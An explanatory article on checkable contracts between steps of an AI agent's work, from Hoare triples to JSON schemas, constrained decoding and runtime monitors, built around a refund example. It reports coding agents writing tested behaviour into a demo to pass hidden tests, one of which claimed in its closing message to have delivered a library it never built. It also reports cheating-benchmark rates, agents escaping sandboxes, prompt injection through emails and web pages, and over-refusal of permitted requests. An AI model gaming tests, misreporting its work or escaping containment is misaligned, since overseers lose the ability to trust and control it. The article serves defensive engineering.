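# Contracts Between the Steps of an AI Agent's Work: Preconditions, Postconditions and Typed Interfaces

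## What is a contract between two steps of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading files, querying databases, running code or sending messages, and carries them out with tools. Long tasks usually fall into steps. For example, one step extracts facts from a document, the next computes something from them, and another acts on the answer. A handoff passes one step's output to the next. A contract is a set of conditions on a step that a machine can check. It specifies the form the step's data must have, what must be true before the step may start (its preconditions), and what must be true of its result before later steps may use it (its postconditions). Some contracts also contain invariants, which are conditions that must stay true throughout the work.

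Computer scientists developed the idea of contracts for ordinary programs, starting in the late 1960s. For those programs, a proof can show that a piece of code satisfies its contract. Nobody can write such a proof for a language model, which explains most of the differences between contracts for agents and contracts for ordinary programs.

### Agents, harnesses and gates

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes coding agents as language-model systems that read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that calls it, runs its tool calls and checks its replies. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes this distinction from Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness has to enforce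 the contract because the model only produces text.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model decides what to do next. It also describes the simplest place for a contract, a chain of model calls with a programmatic check, or "gate", between calls. For instance, a model might write an outline, and code might check it against some criteria before another call turns it into a document. In a workflow, the developer knows every handoff beforehand and can write a contract for each. When the model chooses its own steps, it is more natural to attach contracts to the tools, because the model can change things in the world only through them.

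A gate is reliable only if the data it reads is reliable. An Anthropic engineering post on evaluating agents gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A postcondition that checks only the sentence would pass whether or not the reservation exists. *What makes a harness a harness* concludes that ordinary code should inspect the real state and compare it with what the agent claims.

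### A refund in three steps

The example from here on is an online shop that handles refunds with a three-step agent. Step A reads the customer's message and the order record and lists the returned items. Step B computes the refund. Step C pays it. The customer bought three items at 40 euros each, paying 120 euros in total, and returned one, so the correct refund is 40 euros.

A contract for step B might look like this:

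```
input        order_id   text
             returned   list of item numbers

output       order_id   text
             amount     number (euros)

precondition    "returned" lists at least one item, none of them
                twice, and every one of them is on the order

postcondition   0 < amount ≤ what the customer paid for the order
```

The top half is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the type of value each may hold. A step or tool has a typed interface if its inputs and outputs must fit declared schemas. An invariant for the whole workflow could be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid.

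Amounts of 40 and 120 both satisfy this contract. A stricter postcondition, that the amount must equal the summed prices of the returned items, would accept only 40. But to check it, the harness has to calculate the refund itself, which leaves little reason to ask a model for it. Arithmetic is also unusual in allowing such an exact check. There is no formula for step A, which has to work out from a customer's prose which items came back.

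### Errors and shortcuts

Suppose step B does return 120. The model may have misread the order, which is an error. Or it may have returned the order total because the total always passes the check. This is a shortcut, a way of getting a result accepted without doing the intended work. Researchers also call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compare it to a student who copies another's homework because the reward is for doing well on the assignment.

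An accepted result can differ greatly from the requested one, as a case from programming shows. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a reusable library. A suite of 222 hidden tests compared the copy's behaviour with the original's. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran against a demo application. In twelve of the eighteen runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked, but saw only the names of those that failed. Seven of those twelve runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but the agent had written some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. One of the seven produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent's closing message listed the library's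 parts as delivered. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests.

Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were genuine and the agent passed them. The word "shortcut" also covers such cases and implies nothing about the agent's intentions. Outright cheating is fairly common too. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments with a forbidden aid within reach, such as another candidate's submission or a file containing the answer. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The researchers had planted most of these aids, so the scores measure how readily agents use them when they are available, not how often agents come across them in everyday work.

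### The Hoare triple and the sequencing rule

The exact form of a contract comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a paper of 1969. In today's notation a Hoare triple is

{P} C {Q}

where C is a command, meaning any piece of program (it has nothing to do with step C of the refund). The triple means: if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition.

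For ordinary code one can prove a triple from the program's text alone. Let step B be a single line, amount := 40 × n, where n is the number of returned items, and let the desired postcondition be 0 < amount ≤ 120. Hoare's axiom for assignments states that whatever is to be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the expression beforehand. Putting 40 × n in place of "amount" gives 0 < 40 × n ≤ 120, which for a whole number n means 1, 2 or 3. Hence

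{1 ≤ n ≤ 3} amount := 40 × n {0 < amount ≤ 120}

and this is certain for every run before anyone has run the program once.

Triples join up. If A takes P to Q, and B takes Q to R, then A followed by B takes P to R:

from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}

Hoare called this the rule of composition, and it is why contracts suit long tasks. Suppose step A of the refund workflow guarantees a list of one or more distinct items, all from the order. If the order has three items, the list's length n satisfies 1 ≤ n ≤ 3. Given such a list, step B guarantees an amount above 0 and no higher than 120. Given such an amount, step C guarantees a payment of exactly that size. The chain therefore never refunds more than the customer paid, and we can establish this without considering A and C together.

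By what Hoare calls the rules of consequence, A's postcondition only has to imply B's precondition, not match it word for word. A may therefore guarantee more than B needs, but not less. If A's contract requires only that the list is not empty, the list may contain an item from some other order. B's precondition then fails even though A has kept its contract.

A Hoare triple describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a step that runs forever or stops halfway does not violate it.

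### Who owes what, and who is at fault

Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used the logic to divide responsibility between parts of a program, and built this approach into a programming language, Eiffel. His example is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with a parcel that is too heavy, too big or not paid for. Each party is entitled to what the other owes. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the routine is the supplier, like the courier.

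The same division determines where the fault lies. A failed precondition is a bug in the caller, which should not have made the call, and a failed postcondition is a bug in the routine. In the refund example, if step B receives an item number that is not on the order, the fault lies with step A or with a harness that let A's output through. If B receives a correct list and returns 4,000 euros, the fault is B's. Locating the fault matters more as tasks get longer. Without conditions between steps, the only visible sign of a bug is a wrong payment at the end, which any earlier step might have caused.

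Meyer also allows subcontracting, in which another routine replaces the original. The replacement may accept more inputs, but it may not require more of its callers, and it must guarantee at least as much about its result. The same rule applies when a developer switches step B to a newer model, or when an agent passes the step to another agent.

Two of Meyer's ways of reducing checks do not carry over so easily to agents. In his method, if one routine's postcondition implies the next routine's precondition, the program should make the second call without a test. Eiffel also checked only preconditions by default, because a library released for general use is presumably fairly reliable, while the new program that calls it probably still has bugs. When a model carries out the routine, the routine becomes the part nobody can vouch for, and its postcondition most needs checking.

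Meyer saw a further difficulty in programs that run in parallel. A client may check that a queue has room, but another client may fill it before the first one acts. Similarly, if a second process refunds the same order between the check and the payment, the condition the harness tested is no longer true when step C relies on it.

### Types as the cheapest contract

"The amount is a number" is already a postcondition, though a modest one. It is easy to check because the check needs only the value itself, requires no judgement, and gives the same answer every time. The developer writes the type down once, and standard software rejects replies such as "forty euros" or "40, or possibly 80". Other postconditions need more information. To test whether an amount exceeds what the customer paid, the harness must look up the order, and to test whether the amount is right, something must establish which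 items the customer returned.

A type buys correspondingly little. The values 40, 80, 120 and 4,000 are all numbers.

### When the step is a model call

Hoare's proof no longer works if the line amount := 40 × n is replaced with a request to a language model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 496 such calls in open-source agent programs, writes the new command as C = M(π(x)), where the program inserts its current data x into a prompt template π and the model M returns a reply. The proof now has no expression to substitute, the reply can differ from one run to the next, and text inside x, such as a manipulative customer message, can influence it. Tests only sample the replies, so they can't prove that every reply will satisfy the postcondition. According to the paper, the postcondition of a model call "never holds by construction; it holds only where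 the program checks it".

A check restores the triple in a limited way. If the harness tests Q after the model replies and halts the work when Q is false, the call and the check together satisfy {P} call; check {Q} for any model, because only runs in which Q is true get past the check. This guarantee depends on Hoare's caveat about termination, so the shop can be sure that no amount above 120 euros reaches step C, but not that any amount will. The argument also assumes that the check is correct and that code can decide whether Q is true.

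Not every condition in an agent program has a check behind it. Weng and colleagues grade conditions by how strongly the program makes them hold. Take the rule that step A, which reads whatever customers write, must not pay anyone:

| Strength | The rule in the refund workflow | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The prompt for step A includes "Do not issue payments" | A mistake by the model, or a customer message with contrary instructions |
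| Checked in code | The harness rejects any payment request that comes from step A | A bug in the check |
| Made impossible | Step A has no payment tool | Nothing, as long as there is no other way to pay |

Requests have some effect. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work to their assignments, and found that such lines can reduce cheating substantially but don't reliably prevent it. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored higher with the own-work reminder than without it. In half of the runs with tests, Ma and colleagues told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. Under that instruction, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 kept its library in use in all three runs, while the one built on GPT-5.5 left most of the audited parts of its library unused in two of three. Three runs per agent is very little evidence, but a rule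 whose effect depends on the model is a poor safeguard for a payment.

Withholding the capability is the strongest of these measures, and Weng and colleagues define it as one that cannot fail. In practice, it works only if the boundary around the step blocks every other route to that capability. A step without a payment tool still has a way to pay if it has a general command line and can read a file containing the shop's passwords. Agents can also breach the boundary itself, and Phan and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents broke out of their sandboxes.

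## How does a typed interface restrict what a step can return?

The contract for step B in the refund example lists its fields informally, which is enough for a person. A program needs the contract written in a language with fixed rules, usually JSON Schema. JSON is a plain-text format for data, built from named fields, lists, text, numbers and the values true, false and null. A JSON Schema is a piece of JSON that describes which other pieces of JSON are acceptable. The current specification, *JSON Schema* by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), is a draft on its way to becoming an internet standard.

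Step B's output looks like this in JSON Schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An object is a set of named fields. The "required" line makes both fields compulsory, the last line disallows any others, and "exclusiveMinimum" means the amount must be greater than 0. A validator, ordinary software that compares data with a schema, accepts an order number with the amount 40. It rejects the amount "forty euros", an amount of 0, a reply without an order number, and a reply with an extra "note" field. Other keywords limit a field to a fixed list of values ("enum") or to text that matches a pattern, such as a date.

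### Tools with declared inputs and outputs

Agents use schemas mostly through tools. In function calling, the developer sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a JSON object containing the arguments, and the harness runs the call. If step C is a payment tool that takes an order number and an amount, its input schema is part of both the precondition for the payment and the postcondition for the step that wrote the call.

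By default, the model may still produce arguments that don't fit the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a "strict" setting that enforces the schema while the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this setting ensures that the arguments follow the schema and that the named tool exists.

The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which a server, such as a shop's order system, can offer its tools to any agent. Under its July 2026 specification, every tool has an input schema and may also have an output schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The server must validate all inputs, and if it declares an output schema, it must return results that conform to it. The client, the harness's side of the connection, "should" validate those results. In such standards "should" marks a recommendation, and a harness that skips the check relies on the server to return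 conforming results.

Often a step's output comes with no schema to check it against. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, a survey of the code of 22 popular servers, found eight that sent their data only as JSON text, without a schema. A harness can parse such text, but it has no specification of what the fields should contain.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. Before each one, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one accordingly. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the texts that fit. After every token it works out which tokens the grammar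 allows next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as

p′(next token | text so far) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × 1[the token is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other, and the sign ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For the refund schema, the reply might develop as follows.

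1. At the start, the grammar allows only an opening brace, possibly with the quotation mark that follows it. A friendly opening such as "Sure, here is the refund" is impossible.
2. The first field name has to be "order_id", because OpenAI's models produce the fields in the order of the schema. The order number itself can be any text.
3. After the field name "amount" and its colon, the value must begin with a digit. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "40 euros", 30% to the token 120 and 20% to the token 40. The mask removes the quotation mark. After rescaling, 120 has 60% and 40 has 40%.
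4. If the pick is 40, the closing brace may come next, but so may a decimal point or more digits. The grammar doesn't prevent 40 from growing into 4,000.

The probabilities in the third step are invented, but the effect is real. The model was most likely to write the right amount in the wrong form, and excluding that form made a wrong amount in the right form the most likely reply. Lee and colleagues point out that the mask is applied one token at a time, regardless of what replies the permitted tokens lead to.

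Constrained decoding guarantees only that a completed reply fits the part of the schema that the decoder enforces.

Like Hoare's triple, the guarantee covers only runs that finish properly. A reply may be cut off when it reaches its length limit. Strict parsing exposes this failure, because an object without its closing brace is not valid JSON. A lenient parser that adds missing braces is more dangerous, since it could turn a reply cut off after the digits 12 into a refund of 12 euros when the model was about to write 120. The model may also refuse the request on safety grounds and return a refusal instead of the object. OpenAI marks refusals in a separate field, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents one stop reason for refusals and another for truncation. A refusal from Claude has the same status code as a successful reply, so the harness has to read the stop reason before it uses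 the content.

The decoder also enforces only a subset of JSON Schema, which differs between providers. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists minimum and maximum values for numbers as supported, except for fine-tuned models. Anthropic's decoder doesn't support them. Most of its SDKs move such a limit from the schema into the field's description, where the model can read it, and the SDKs that validate replies check the limit afterwards. One provider's decoder can therefore guarantee that a refund is greater than 0, while with another provider the model is only asked to comply and its reply is checked afterwards. Even when a schema gives a fixed list of values, Claude may return one with different capitalization, without any error. A harness that uses case-sensitive comparison would then fail to recognize a correct reply.

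### Validate and retry

The older method lets the model write freely and then checks the result. The harness puts the schema into the prompt and asks for JSON only. A parser reads the reply as JSON, and a validator compares it with the schema. If either fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and calls the model again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In Python, developers often write the schema with Pydantic, a library that turns a description of the fields into a validator and lets them add their own checks in ordinary code.

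The Model Context Protocol uses the same idea for tool calls. If an argument fails the server's checks, the server returns an error, which the client should pass to the model so that the model can act on it. The specification's example is an error message that rejects a departure date because it "must be in the future" and includes the current date. No fixed schema could contain that rule, since the earliest acceptable date changes every day.

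As with the check on step B's amount, only replies that pass the check get through, and possibly none will. Each attempt also requires another call to the model. The advantage of this method is that the check can be anything a programmer can write, including a lookup in the order database. The two methods work well together because constrained decoding prevents most errors of form, and code then tests the finished object for whatever the grammar left out.

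### What a schema expresses badly or not at all

A schema can enforce some conditions that seem to need a separate check, such as the requirement that step A list only items on the order. If the harness first looks up the order and writes its three item numbers into the schema as the only allowed values, constrained decoding prevents the model from naming any other. OpenAI's example does something similar for a database query, where the model can choose only columns that exist. This is stronger than checking the output afterwards, and it establishes most of step B's precondition before B begins.

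The typed interface doesn't guarantee the whole contract, which also requires that no item appear twice. JSON Schema has a keyword for this, but neither provider lists it among the features its decoder supports. A reply that lists the same item twice would pass, and the customer would get two refunds for one return unless the harness checked for duplicates.

Relations between fields are harder to express in a schema. Suppose step A's output also contained a count of the returned items, which must equal the length of the list. JSON Schema can enforce this only by listing every case, such as one item with a count of 1 and two items with a count of 2. That is clumsy but possible for lists of up to five items, and impractical for fifty. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) says that JSON Schema can't express checks of this kind, which is slightly too strong. But a schema can't require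 one field to repeat a value that the model has chosen freely in another, because nobody can list the possible values beforehand. In Pydantic, either rule takes a line or two of code.

A schema can express a condition that depends on the outside world only by copying in the relevant value. The harness could write "maximum": 120 into step B's schema for this order, but every order would then need a new schema, which the provider would have to convert into a new grammar. In a 2024 post, OpenAI reported that this conversion takes under ten seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. The copied value can also go out of date before the payment.

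A schema can't ensure that a value is correct. If it allows only the three item numbers on the order, the model still has to work out which of them the customer sent back, and any of the three will pass. OpenAI warns in its guide that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may make up values to do so.

### How often replies still break the format

Verma measured how validate-and-retry works with recent models when only the prompt enforces the schema. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps. The first identified the people, places or organizations in the question, the second gathered facts about them, and the third wrote an answer with a confidence level. Each step had its own Pydantic schema, which the prompt included in full except for one rule about identifiers. A failed reply went back to the model with the error message,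 up to three times. The questions came from two public collections, one of general knowledge and one about company finances. Verma ran the experiment in August 2026 and analysed 3,997 replies.

Overall, 28.2% of the replies failed validation, but one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Excluding that model, the rate was 9.3%.

| Model | Replies that failed | Most common cause |
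|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned in place of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over the length limit |
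| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |

The rates at the bottom of the table rest on nine to fourteen failures each, so the order there means little.

Broken JSON by itself caused almost none of the failures. In 60.5% of them, the model had put the JSON inside a code fence, the marks that chat programs use to display code, although the prompt explicitly forbade this. Another 23.4% exceeded a length limit, and 11.2% did not match a required pattern. In one of the pattern failures, the schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter because its author had not thought of names that begin with a number. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but breaks the rule.

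The length failures also came partly from the contract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same stored replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 of that model's length failures passed and no other result changed. If no later step needs the text to be that short, such a limit only causes retries.

Only 48% of the fenced replies were valid after Verma stripped the code fence, and nearly all of the rest contained text that was too long. This weakened the retry loop, because the parser had stopped at the fence and its error message didn't include the length problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 fenced its first reply in all 475 of its steps and eventually produced a valid reply in 451. In the other 24, the first reply already contained the over-long field, and the model had usually received only one message about the length before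 its attempts ran out. Verma suggests that the harness should strip the fence first and then report any remaining errors, but did not test this.

Retries repaired most failures. Of 973 runs through the three steps, 948 finished, and seven of the models finished every run. GPT-4o mini failed only one run, by breaking the one rule that the prompt had left out. The study covers one author's schemas and didn't use the providers' strict modes, so it can't show how often those modes fail. It also tested only whether replies fitted the schema, not whether the answers were correct.

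### Does the format cost accuracy?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that the decline is larger with stricter formats, as Fan (2026) recounts in *Capacity, Not Format*. Later experiments have confirmed the effect for some models and found little or none for others.

Very small models can lose a lot of accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model received 1,000 generated problems, including two-step arithmetic, simple logic and keeping track of who holds an object. In one condition Ray requested JSON in the prompt, and in another the decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

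Enforcing the schema raised the share of replies that fitted it from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The loss was smaller for a program that has to use the replies, because many of the right answers given without enforcement were in replies the program couldn't read. The share both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The bigger change was that failures became harder to detect. The share of replies that fitted the schema but contained a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so nearly all failures passed the check, whereas without enforcement many were visible and a retry could have caught them.

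Ray's calendar experiment avoids that complication. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool, and every reply fitted the schema, whether the schema was enforced or only included in the prompt. The model got 91.5% of the calls right with the schema only in the prompt, but 48.0% with enforcement. Of the 104 incorrect calls under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a call for 180 minutes. The schema allowed any whole number of at least 1, so the calendar would have booked three hours.

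Models seem to do better when they can reason before formatting their answer. In a smaller trial with four models, 26.8% of answers were correct and usable when an answer-only schema was enforced. That rose to 36.5% when the schema had an extra field for reasoning, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem in free text before packaging the answer. The trial had only 20 problems of each type, and Ray treats the result as a guide for design. In the calendar experiment, late packaging scored the same 91.5% as the prompt alone, but this is not further evidence because Ray produced the late-packaging result by reformatting the prompt-alone replies.

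It is less clear how far this applies to larger models, or which part of the process lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared asking for a format with enforcing it on six models with downloadable weights. Asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on three such models. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on one model and 25.3 on another. A developer can't infer the effect on one model from the effect on another, and the simplest way to measure it is to run the same tasks with and without enforcement.

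Lee and colleagues tested four models available only through a provider and found that asking for a format caused almost no loss of performance in three of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Fan found that the same model's accuracy on hard competition mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's schema probably explains the difference. It required the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a verified list of steps as well as the answer, and many replies reached the length limit before they were complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no measurable loss with the same schema. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan concludes that requiring a format reduces accuracy when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do.

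Tool calls can make this worse. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and its accuracy on the hard mathematics fell from 60% to 10%. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% when it solved the problem in ordinary text and then converted the solution to JSON. With no required format, its accuracy was 89.0%.

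Another model can also do the conversion. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SLOT*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn free text into JSON. With constrained decoding, the model's output fitted the schema 99.5% of the time and scored 94.0% for similarity to the correct content. But a second model adds a handoff, and its output can score high on similarity and still contain the wrong refund amount. The harness could at least check that the amount in the JSON matches the one in the first model's text.

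When a single call has to do everything, the order of the fields matters, because the model can't use a field it hasn't written yet. An explanation written before an amount can improve it, but one written afterward can only justify the amount already given. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation, because a field that requests the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. Its decoder also puts required fields before optional ones, so Claude will write a required amount before an optional explanation even if the developer lists the explanation first.

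## How are preconditions and postconditions checked while an agent runs?

A schema describes one piece of data at a time. It can cap a refund at 120 euros, but it can't require that somebody approved the refund first, because the approval is a separate event. To enforce such a rule, the harness needs a monitor, a program that records what the agent has done and checks each proposed action against that record. Several designs from 2026 work this way, though they mostly check tool calls and not the model's reasoning.

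### Rules over the record of calls

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Each contract covers a single call. For rules that connect several calls, the Soteria system keeps a trace, which is a list of all calls so far with their arguments and results. A policy rule is a logical formula about the trace.

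One rule for an airline's agent is that it may cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation:

∀ c₁: Cancel(x, reason) ∃ c₂: Lookup(x′) such that c₂ ≺ c₁ and x = x′

In words, each cancellation c₁ of a reservation x must come after a lookup c₂ of the same reservation (c₂ ≺ c₁). Suppose the agent has looked up only reservation RES456, and the model now proposes to cancel RES123.

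1. The monitor tests the cancellation tool's precondition, for example that the reservation number is valid.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace provisionally, with the result left blank, and evaluates the formula. The only earlier lookup concerned RES456, so the formula is false.
3. It blocks the call and tells the model why. The cancellation tool has not run.
4. The model looks up RES123. No rule forbids this, so the tool runs and the monitor records the result.
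5. The model proposes the cancellation again. The trace now contains a matching lookup, and the call goes through.
6. The monitor compares the tool's result with its postcondition. If the reservation's status isn't "cancelled", the whole run stops.

The rule requires a lookup but doesn't require the model to use the result. A stricter rule from the same set requires an earlier check to have returned "true", confirming that none of the reservation's flights has been flown. Another requires the amount of a refund to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the reservation. Soteria checks this by tracking which results contributed to which values, but an amount that depends on the right data can still be wrong.

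Soteria also checks a plan before the agent makes its first call. The model writes the plan as a small program with branches, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every path through it satisfies the preconditions and policy rules and that no path gets stuck. The proof assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts. It can't cover the model itself, which may depart from the plan, so the monitor still checks each call. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the plan to work out how to continue.

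He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: airline reservations, retail orders, and office and file work from a collection called Toolathlon. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, the results were:

| Tasks | Completed, no monitor | Completed without a violation, no monitor | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
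| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model, but this was nearly guaranteed because its monitor enforced the same 98 formulas that the researchers used to count violations. They had written the formulas with a model's help in a few hours per benchmark, and corrected or added some while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. Opus completed far more of the airline and retail tasks with Soteria than without it, but fewer of the Toolathlon tasks.

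Planning also contributes to Soteria's gains. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail order and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had a plan. The advantage is less certain with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs of the airline tasks with a reduced planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also adds to the cost. With Opus, an airline task cost an average of 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without any monitor.

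Checking only the final result would have missed many of the violations. In one airline task, an agent without a monitor upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether any of its flights had already been flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the database ended up in the expected state.

### A refund rule in temporal logic

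*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which states its rules in temporal logic. This logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not": G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the agent's next action" and U "until". A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. Software translates both into automata, simple machines that change state as events occur, so checking a contract requires no language model and gives the same result every time.

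Their refund example requires approval before any refund and limits the amount to 42 dollars. In euros, for the shop's customer who is owed 40, the guarantee is

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

At any moment, the contract has one of three verdicts. FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee in a way no later event can repair. IDLE means that the environment has irreparably broken the assumption, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee. ACTIVE covers everything else, including duties the agent has yet to perform. The contract here has no assumption about the environment, so it can't become IDLE. A short run might go as follows:

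| Event | Verdict | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | ACTIVE | Approval is missing but may still come | None |
| The agent proposes a refund of 40 | FAIL | A refund before approval can't be repaired later | Block |
| Approval arrives | ACTIVE | The first half of the guarantee now holds | None |
| The agent proposes a refund of 120 | FAIL | The amount is over 42 | Block |
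| The agent proposes a refund of 40 | ACTIVE | Both halves hold | Run the tool |
| The session ends | ACTIVE | The agent has broken nothing | None |

After each block the monitor removes the rejected call from its record, so the verdict returns to ACTIVE and the agent can continue.

"Until" in this logic requires the approval to happen eventually, so the verdict becomes FAIL if a customer isn't entitled to a refund and the agent correctly ends the session without seeking approval. Xiao and colleagues give another version of the ordering rule that avoids this by adding "or no refund ever happens".

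An IDLE verdict could be dangerous if the harness treated it as permission to proceed. Suppose the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the service sends an invalid one. In Meyer's terms, the client has broken its side of the contract, so the supplier owes nothing. A shop would still not want its agent to pay out on that authorization. When ContrAgent supervises a live agent, it therefore rejects events that permanently break an assumption as well as those that break a guarantee.

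Some requirements have no deadline. If a rule says that every refund must eventually get a confirmation message, an unfinished run can't violate the rule, because the agent might still send the message. ContrAgent leaves the verdict at ACTIVE, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and changes the verdict to FAIL if the agent still doesn't send the message.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare.

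| Method | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests, and using a second model as a judge was even worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68%, because stopping a weak model's wrong calls doesn't make it find the right ones.

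SOPBench suits this method because its procedures consist largely of explicit conditions and numerical limits, but the contracts still caught only about 75% of violations when the researchers replayed a large set of recorded unsafe runs. The researchers attribute the missed violations to rules missing from the library, because correcting the way of reading the record that most affected the result raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

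ContrAgent also misses harm that involves no suspicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The contracts lowered the attacks' success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent had made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's reply.

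The number of violations counted also depends on which rules are in the library. In recorded customer-service runs, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

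### Contracts that allow for chance

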